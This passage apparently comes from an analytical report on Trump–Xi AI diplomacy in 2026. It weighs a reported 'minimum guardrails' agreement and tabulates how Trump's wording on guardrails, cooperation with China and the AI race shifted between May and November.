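One outlet, BigGo Finance, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the two leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. If true, this would be the clearest fulfillment of what Trump said in May. But the report did not identify any of the guardrails, and the Chinese ministry, which had good reason to publicize such an agreement, described none. According to the same report, Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into what it meant. Until either government confirms the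 reported agreement, the evidence for it is too weak to rely on.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for what Xi calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan could eventually include AI. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue, and the White House had promised another exchange by November. The leaders plainly discussed the subject, but it is unclear whether officials also held a second session of their own.

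The two governments continued to compete in the meantime. BigGo Finance reported that Washington had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. In September, Xi had said that the two countries should not guard against each other.

Trump and Xi expect to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Florida in December. The summit is an awkward place for an AI agreement because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. They could still meet separately and announce something about the channel, such as who will staff it.

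### Trump's wording in May, September and November

The table sets Trump's own statements beside the ones that Chinese officials attributed to him.

| Occasion | On limits | On working with China | On the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 15, on the plane | "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" | "We're going to work together" | "We're leading by a lot" |
| May 21, in the Oval Office | "I discussed it" | Nothing | The two countries "are fighting for it"; others are "way behind" |
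| September 24, on Truth Social | Leave AI "exactly where it is"; "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" | "That is China's position also" | Nothing |
| September 24, in China's readout | Nothing | "Maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI" | Nothing |
| November 19, to APEC leaders | Be careful with the "bad elements"; oppose rules that "control and stifle SI" | Nothing about AI in the reported passages | Proud to be the world leader in AI, as Anadolu Ajansı reported |
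| November 19, in China's account | Nothing specific | Cooperation on "super intelligence" | Nothing |

Trump's view of AI's dangers hardly changed. He mentioned "drawbacks" on the plane and "bad elements" in Shenzhen, both times only after praising the technology. If anything, he was a little more cautious in November, since he told the other leaders to watch AI carefully.

In May, "guardrail" meant something that Trump and Xi might create together, but by September it meant an American government department that already existed. Trump did not use the word in the reported parts of his November speech, and he spoke of regulation as something that other people wanted to impose on the United States.

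Trump also stopped promising cooperation in public. He had promised it on the plane with growing confidence, but in September he went no further than a remark about common interests. The explicit calls for cooperation on AI in September and November come from Chinese accounts of private meetings. The work continued under Bessent, who says he was following Trump's instructions.
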